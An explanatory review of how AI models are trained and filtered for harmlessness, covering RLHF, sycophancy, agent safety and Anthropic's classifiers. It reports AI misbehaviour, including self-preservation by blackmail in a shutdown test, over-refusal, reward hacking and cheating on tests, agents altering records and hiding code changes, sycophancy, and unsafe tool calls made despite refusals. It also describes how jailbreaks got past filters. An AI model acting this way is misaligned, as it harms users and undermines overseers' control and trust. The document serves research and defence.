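In the lower rows, the gap is zero or negative. A gap of zero is expected when a request disguises its purpose so well that the reward model does not penalize compliance, and training then leaves the harmful rate unchanged. A negative gap arises when raters reward compliance, and training then makes the model more harmful. The last column covers requests worded so that the starting model nearly always complies. For these requests, even a strong preference for harmlessness leaves a substantial harmful rate.

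Real training does not reach π* exactly, so these numbers are only illustrative. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, set the weight on the divergence to only 0.001. At that weight, a gap of 4 would in theory remove almost all harmful answers. Bai and colleagues thought that the penalty had very little effect in practice and might be unnecessary. The model stayed near its starting point mostly because training ended after a limited number of steps.

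Training for longer would not necessarily have helped, because the reward model only estimates human preferences. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a language model against the first reward model and checked its answers with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave consistently higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit the first one's errors.

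Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the two language models, r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and Z cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. A developer can put this expression into the loss from the second step and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The method is simpler than standard RLHF and did as well or better in their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. But it has the same target, π*, so the same harmful answers remain.

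### Results from 2022 and 2023

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with two versions of the same size, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one, InstructGPT, with RLHF. They gave each model 1,729 prompts from a set designed to draw out toxic language, with and without an instruction to be respectful. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 with the instruction, but had no advantage without it. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

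The supervised version was the least toxic of the three, but raters liked its answers least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or degenerate text, so its lower toxicity is a poor argument for stopping after the first step. Still, on this test RLHF mostly made the model better at following instructions. Scores did not improve significantly on either bias benchmark, and instructing the model to be respectful raised its measured bias.

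InstructGPT's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps its greatest limitation, is less surprising because raters put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something harmful. They put harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so the training achieved its aim, but it wasn't designed to produce refusals.

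Bai and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to use a model for help with ordinary tasks and choose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. Another group tried to get harmful answers from the model and chose the more harmful of the two, which the researchers then treated as the rejected answer. The core dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The researchers trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both.

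One study compared models trained with RLHF only on helpfulness data with models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Since both kinds of model went through RLHF, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of harmlessness training. It was far easier to get harmful answers from the helpful-only models. The models trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful and still very helpful. The study reports these results as ratings derived from crowdworkers' preferences, similar to chess ratings, which rank the models clearly but don't show how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded.

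The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was even clearer in the reward models. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and a model trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. For example, if someone wants to rob a bank, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one. RLHF therefore reduces harmful answers when the preferences used in training include harmlessness, but not necessarily otherwise.

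Early models in the same study also over-refused, giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and gets a very good harmlessness score, and because the crowdworkers always picked the worse answer, the model was rarely trained on good answers to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed the problem. Larger reward models also lost less accuracy on helpfulness when the researchers weighted harmlessness ten times as heavily. The smallest lost 7.4% of its accuracy and the largest lost 1.5%. The trained models wrote more positively about every social group, but biases between groups remained.

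Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compared four kinds of model at three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters: a plain model; one with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that wrote several answers and kept the best; and one trained with RLHF. Only the RLHF models became harder to provoke into harmful answers as they grew, while the others stayed about the same. This does not establish that RLHF was best at every size, because another kind of model could have been consistently hard to provoke, but it was a reason to expect more from RLHF than from prompting as models got larger.

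OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that after RLHF, models could still give advice on committing crimes and could also refuse innocuous requests, partly because the instructions to raters had left gaps. OpenAI therefore added rule-based reward models to GPT-4's training. Each is a copy of GPT-4 that uses a written rubric to sort answers into categories such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. GPT-4 earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests known to be safe. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the later version suggested some places and discouraged smoking.

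GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policy on sensitive topics, such as medical advice and self-harm, 29% more often. On a standard test, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5 was an older and weaker model, these figures don't isolate the effect of safety training.

The report does compare GPT-4 before and after this training on two other measures. After training, the model was much better at avoiding common misconceptions, but its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. Jailbreaks still worked, and OpenAI recommended monitoring for abuse in addition to training.

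### Written principles and written policies

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already gone further towards replacing human raters than the rule-based reward models did. It starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless, and uses no human labels for harm. The model answers harmful requests, then criticises and rewrites its answers using a written principle. The researchers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use those choices to train the reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

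The formula for π* stays the same, and only the source of r changes. A developer can now change a rule by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting human labels again, and crowdworkers don't have to read as much upsetting material. The developer can also write a principle that calls for refusals with explanations, which the earlier data could not teach. Correlated failure is also a risk here, because the reward gap will be close to zero for requests that both the rating model and the model in training misread.

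A model trained this way still does not consult the principles when it answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the model to do so. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The developer adds the relevant safety policy to a request, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the reasoning and the answer. A second model with access to the policy filters out the unsafe examples. The developer then removes the policy from the request and trains on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. A reinforcement learning stage follows.

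Reasoning before answering should help most with disguised requests, because the model can work out what a request means before deciding whether to fulfil it. In an example from OpenAI, a user encodes a request for help with avoiding detection by the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, recognises the trick, goes through the policy and refuses. This single example doesn't show how often the method works. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, which is consistent with the view that training reweights existing behaviours.

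### Partial answers in place of refusal

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show how o3 could still fail. They asked it for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material in two ways. It answered in full when the request sounded like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Since both requests were for the same information, at least one response must have been wrong. They argue that this happens because refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intention, which is often unknowable, when it should judge whether the answer would be dangerous.

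Safe completion lets the model answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous specifics, or decline and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety and another scores its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the final reward is the product of the two scores.

Because OpenAI multiplies the two scores, an answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it is. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a careful general answer scores 0.6 and 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the general answer gets the highest reward. Adding the scores would give the dangerous answer 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, which is nearly a tie. With multiplication, rewards can never differ by more than 1. If the training also penalises divergence as in standard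 RLHF, β has to be small. At β = 1, a 20% harmful rate would fall only to 8.4%, while at β = 0.25 it would fall to 0.5%.

OpenAI used safe completion in GPT-5, but a comparison of two smaller models is more informative because they differed only in their safety training. Yuan and colleagues gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and collected four answers to each. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers than the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear. The two were about equally safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious prompts.

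The safe-completion model was also more helpful. On a scale from 1 to 4, its gains were small but significant for harmless and dual-use prompts, so there is no sign that it became safer by refusing too often. The gain for malicious prompts was more than a full point, but this overstates the improvement. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point just by adding the advice. Helpfulness was also scored only for answers already graded safe. The dual-use result is the one that supports the method, but it comes from comparing two kinds of safety training and does not show how either would compare with none.

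### Harm and over-refusal in a 2026 model

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different filters, and compares that model with a less protected version. The model's later training aims to teach it the values in a written constitution. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" variant, with reduced harmlessness training, to find out what the model can do.

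In one test, the model had to run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media over several weeks, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame divisions between groups. At the highest difficulty, the helpful-only variant had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two tasks. The fully trained version refused to take part, so harmlessness training prevented campaigns that the model could otherwise run almost perfectly. But both tasks obviously broke Anthropic's rules and were not disguised, which made them among the easiest harmful requests to refuse.

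Anthropic's broader test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, with separate sets of harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic ran each model on the API with no system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) and again with the system prompt from its chat service, claude.ai. Production filters were off in both cases.

| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai prompt |
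| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.91% | 0.03% | Not offered | Not offered |

Without a system prompt, the new model gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as Mythos 5, although it was the more capable of the two. It refused none of the harmless requests. The results don't show a simple trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because Sonnet 5 had the highest over-refusal rate in the table but was not the safest model. Refusal rates also depend on the questions. In a separate test of political even-handedness, the new model refused 2.1% of prompts, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5.

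Most of the shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details meant to reduce harm. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of these answers discouraged drug use. Someone who works with drug users might well consider some of them good. Partial answers make such disagreements more likely because the model has to judge which details are safe.

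The system prompt cut harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about 11, and raised over-refusal by only 0.34 percentage points. The training was the same in both runs, so the written instructions account for the improvement. InstructGPT also became less toxic when told to be respectful, though the effect was far smaller. For Opus 5, the same approach cut harmful answers by a factor of only 2.5, which suggests that the benefit of a prompt depends a good deal on the model.

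The new model did less well in longer conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without a system prompt, compared with 54% for Mythos 5. Each figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so the two models can't be distinguished on this test. With the claude.ai system prompt, the new model's share rose to 94%. The prompt also raised its share on child safety from 84% to 100%, but didn't improve it on election integrity, where it went from 90% to 88%. Anthropic had also updated the claude.ai prompt for the previous generation of models, which largely fixed regressions on suicide and self-harm.

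Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the new model sometimes helped before clarifying what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic exercise. The claude.ai prompt only partly corrected these behaviors, and it does not apply to products that other companies build on the API. Anthropic encourages those companies to write similar instructions, especially where users may be in distress.

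## Harms that feedback training misses or adds

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for the score. If people give better ratings to answers that agree with them, the trained model will agree more, even with false or dangerous beliefs. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is a particular risk for vulnerable users. For example, a model may encourage someone who has decided to stop taking a medicine they need, even if no refusal rule covers the question or the reply.

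### How rewarding approval rewards flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. They start from the ideal trained model π*, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β). Take a question in which the user has revealed a false belief, and let p be the starting model's chance of agreeing with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree, and m₀ the average over answers that correct the user. Training changes the chance of agreement by

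p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training changes little, so the danger is greatest on questions where the model agrees in some answers but not in others.

An average of exponentiated scores depends heavily on the few highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 4. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 against 0.4. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training ends up agreeing 28% of the time with β = 4, which keeps it near its starting point, but 50% of the time with β = 1. A developer who looked only at average scores, or only at a lightly trained model, would expect flattery to fall.

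The bias toward agreeing with the user comes from the raters. If their choices fit the usual reward-model formula, answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward exactly when raters favour them in average log-odds. Raters may favour them because agreement feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but chatbot users who click a thumbs-up button are usually rating answers to their own prompts.

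One study tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. The researchers took factual questions, added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less on the rest, so the same reward model can make a chatbot more truthful on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

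Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and they prove that a suitable penalty is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They have not tried the penalty in training. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

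On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. This explanation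 fits the theory well, but OpenAI gave no measurement of how much each change contributed, so the user ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

The model had passed its pre-release checks, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Tests of general behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. One weakness of the trial was that its metrics included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

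By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem in early use. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early test phase and said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. This last change addresses the reward itself and is probably the hardest to carry out, because users can rate a response immediately, while their long-term satisfaction is harder to measure.

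Training other than RLHF can also produce or preserve sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself across repeated samples or reworded questions and needs few human labels. The researchers first made open-weight models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on examples in which the user gave a correct sum and the model confirmed it. They measured sycophancy by whether the models also confirmed wrong sums. They then applied seven consistency methods, and sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs.

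Consistency training raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), but the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani credit RLHF with preventing the increase. However, instruction tuning also includes supervised training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, and they ran the larger models only once each. The finding also doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues, because a model's first round of RLHF could make it more sycophantic and still make later training less likely to increase sycophancy further.

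### Why good behaviour in chat may not carry over to agents

Most refusal training has rewarded models only for writing a refusal. That can be enough for a chatbot, but an agent must also refrain from carrying out the request.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often five open-weight models made unsafe tool calls in response to harmful requests they had refused in chat. The researchers wrote one version of each request for plain chat and matching versions for a model with tools that could, for example, transfer money or retrieve patient records. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden actions, such as making a payment without the required approval.

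| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call | Same, with safety reminders in the system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refuse equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals fail to carry over to tool use more than twice as often. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so the wording may explain some of the gap between chat and tool use. But larger commercial models show the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models and found 219 cases in which a model refused in text but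 attempted a forbidden call, even with safety reminders in place.

Gupta and colleagues traced part of the problem to a pattern of activations associated with refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) proposes two further reasons, based on tests of models that handle images: the original harmful request becomes a smaller part of the model's input as tool results accumulate, and the model concentrates on reporting those results. Showing the model the request and image again before its final answer partly restored its refusals.

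Chat training sometimes carries over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. The rate of harmful tool calls dropped by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral Nemo 12B and by 54.8 for Hermes 3, but by only 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Results for other models were less clear. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, made fewer harmful calls but also fewer legitimate ones. Each result comes from a single training run, which is enough to show that transfer can happen but not to predict when.

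Anthropic found the same gap in its own products. In one of its tests, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In the longer account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to Claude 4's harmlessness training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They concluded that the training had failed to discourage the behaviour rather than taught it. When Anthropic reran a small version of the training, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about a different AI.

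Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios very similar to three tests of misbehaviour, but the rate of misbehaviour across those tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also explained the values behind the decision. Training on a much smaller set of ordinary chats, in which the model gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, brought the rate to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. In a separate experiment, adding tool descriptions to harmlessness training produced a small but significant improvement, although the model never needed the tools.

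Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, that is weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The training that removed blackmail evidently did not cover everything an agent might do wrong, since in follow-up simulated deployments Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy.

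### What later training does to earlier safety

Developers usually train a model further after safety training, for coding, search or a customer's own task, and this can undo refusals even when the new data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that models complied with more than 52% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, chosen to conflict least with the earlier safety training. Africa and Mani found that harmful compliance rose after consistency training in 489 of 494 runs, though the average score remained low, at 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

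Training models to search made them less safe in a way that a normal refusal test would have missed. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, rewarded instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters for answering factual questions correctly using a search tool. On ordinary harmful requests, the models' refusal scores stayed above 91 out of 100 in both families, within a point of the originals'. Under a simple stress test, however, the safety of the search queries fell by up to 68.6% in Qwen and 69.6% in Llama from its level before search training. Even without the stress test, the Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases.

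This happens because training rewards queries that closely match the question, which are more likely to find the answer. The original models had often turned a harmful request into a safer search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime, and the new reward discourages this. Yang and colleagues fixed the problem without harmful training data by locating a direction in the model's activations linked to harmful searches and penalising queries that moved along it. This restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps without making the answers less accurate. They tested the models alone, so a commercial system with filters might have blocked some of the searches.

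Earlier safety training can also protect a model from a bad reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users, half of whom approved of answers that were bad for them. The model gave general advice in one setting, discussed politics in another, and acted as a therapy chatbot in the third, where a user might want an excuse to drink. The researchers measured how much more each model encouraged or flattered the users who rewarded it for doing so.

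Larger models did less harm in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) settings. To find out whether size or safety training protected the larger therapy chatbots, Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two base models of 7 billion parameters. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. The protection therefore came from safety training. This kind of reinforcement learning can reward a model only for answers it produces, and safety training had made harmful answers too rare to be reinforced.

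The reversal in the other settings seems to come from larger models being better at picking up cues about users. The therapy prompt stated that some users were vulnerable, and larger models responded with caution. In the advice setting, the only clue was a writing style that sought approval, which larger models were better at noticing and exploiting. When the researchers changed the advice bot into a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. When they also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in style, the pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting. The study shows that safety training was not enough in the other two settings, but not that it made anything worse, because the researchers tested base models only in the therapy setting. Early testing would not have helped much either, since one Qwen model showed no extra harm for the first half of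 training and then became more harmful than the smallest models.

A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Eshuijs and colleagues, found that reward hacking (earning rewards by cheating) in production training led to wider misbehaviour, both on safety tests and on realistic agent tasks. The remedies that worked included more varied safety training and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to do so afterwards.

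Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether a model that had been taught a character well would resist rewards for acting against it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded both this model and the original for breaking those rules.

Rewarding harmful answers to requests in one particular disguise raised the original model's harmful rate on new requests of that kind from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60% in that time and nearly caught up with the original model after 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other prompts held their rate to 65%. The rule against harm apparently did not cause the delay, because a model trained without that rule learned to give harmful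 answers about as slowly.

The constitution changed how the models justified harmful answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could look for such excuses. In the cheating experiment, though, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats on one of the two coding tests, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

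Some effects of the character training survived in behaviour that the later training had not rewarded. After training that encouraged cheating at coding, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on written tasks. After training on harmful answers, they lied hardly more than before, while the original model lied more. Stating the reasons for the rules made little difference, which fits poorly with Anthropic's experience, but the study covers one fairly small model and one round of character training per constitution. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that safety training may have lasted in earlier studies because the later training did not reward the opposite behaviour. That can't be the full explanation, since 100 harmless examples were enough to break refusals in another study.

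### The limits of human judgement

Better data would fix some of these failures, but others come from using people's judgements as the reward. A reward model reduces raters' disagreement to a single score. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer a cautious answer about drug use and 30%, perhaps those who work with drug users, always prefer a practical one. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two answers' scores. It would learn the same gap if every rater had the same mild preference for caution, so the scores don't show that raters disagreed. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a model that gave both answers equally often before training would give the practical one about 0.02% of the time afterwards.

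Raters also miss errors. A rater who shares a user's misconception will mark the correction as wrong, and one who rates an answer immediately can't know whether the advice will turn out badly in a month. With agents, raters may read the model's text without checking its tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn, so a rater who read only the text would have rewarded the model for refusing while it carried out the request.

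Replacing people with a model that applies written rules avoids some of this, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to try it. But either kind of judge is unreliable in situations its training didn't cover. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's existing reward model to select good examples of agent behaviour, they got worse results than with a simple check that the agent had not misbehaved. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was bad at judging what an agent should do in such a situation. Khursheed and colleagues used an AI judge to reward their models for giving the right answers to questions about not gaming a metric, but the models cheated just as much when they went back to writing code.

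## Filters that block requests and answers

A filter blocks only requests or answers that score above its threshold. Training instead changes how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, and later training can reverse that change. A developer can retrain a filter in a few weeks without changing the model, but the filter covers only harms that someone has described beforehand and that are visible in the text.

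### From a written policy to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters, starting from a written policy called a constitution. (This is separate from the document that sets out Claude's values.) The policy lists what to block and what to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is listed as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. Without the list of what to allow, the filter would tend to treat all of chemistry as dangerous.

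To turn the policy into training examples, the researchers had a model without harmlessness training write requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and reworded these examples, disguised some of them with known jailbreaks, and added a pool of ordinary conversations from contractors. When the policy changes, the developer can generate new examples and train again.

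Next, the researchers fine-tuned language models to produce a score. A request filter can score the whole request at once. Filtering answers is harder because the service sends the answer as the model writes it. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the answer filter estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer once the estimate passes the threshold.

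Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On one public collection of long chats, for example, the filters could raise the false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point.

The model's developer also decides what happens when a filter flags a request or answer. The service can refuse, cut the answer off, or hand the request to a weaker model. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic hands flagged requests in its own apps to a weaker model and tells the user. For developers who use the model through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and gives a reason by default, but they can choose to have a weaker model answer.

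A filter that scores well can still fail because of mistakes in this last step. During Anthropic's first public test, one participant seemed to have beaten the filters completely because a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the answer filter had flagged the text.

### The first large test

Sharma and colleagues tested two different systems, and the results are easy to run together.

The first was a strict prototype that people attacked by hand. Anthropic invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying, and none of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would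 give. Several of the best reports mainly exploited the grading, which gave points for very long answers and for information that was hardly dangerous. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

The second system was meant to be usable, and it covered only chemical weapons. The researchers ran an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training data. Anthropic reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded without filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), with a larger rise for questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

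The 86% comes only from attempts that had already worked on a model without harmlessness training, so it does not mean that Claude usually gave in to such requests. On a sample of prompts from the human contest, where participants had often watered down the questions, the trained model's break rate was 14% without filters. The prototype's request filter reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer filter reduced it to 0.5%. The filters cut the break rate by a factor of just under 20 on the automated attempts and 28 on the contest prompts, and these reductions are better evidence of the filters' effectiveness than any of the individual rates.

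Neither test showed that a filter could both withstand determined human attackers and rarely refuse ordinary requests. The system that people attacked refused nearly half of all traffic, while the usable one faced only automated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic later had people attack a more practical system of the same design, they found four jailbreaks that got it to answer every target question in at least half the detail.

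### Reading the request, the answer or both

A filter that reads only the request can't take the model's answer into account. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that this is the root cause of over-blocking, because the filter can block a worrying request that the model would have answered with a harmless refusal or warning. For models that handle images, they trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer would be harmful. They report about the same protection as existing filters, with far fewer harmless requests refused.

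A filter that reads only the answer can miss harmful content, because an answer in an agreed code can look innocent without the request that explains it. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had got past Anthropic's filters by exploiting the fact that requests and answers were checked separately. Disguising the exchange also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find a disguise that reduced the model's capability less.

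The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks the answer together with the request as the model writes it. Attackers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the older system. The new filter cost 50% more to run because a larger model was needed to check the answers.

Studies of other guard models (language models trained as filters) also tend to favour showing them the answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that a guard may pass a request but flag it once it also has the answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested four guards on the same cases, presented either as a user's request or as a model's answer. All four did better when the cases were presented as answers, and on one benchmark WildGuard was close to guessing when they were presented as requests. Since the material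 was the same, part of the advantage seems to come from how developers train guards, not from extra evidence in the answer.

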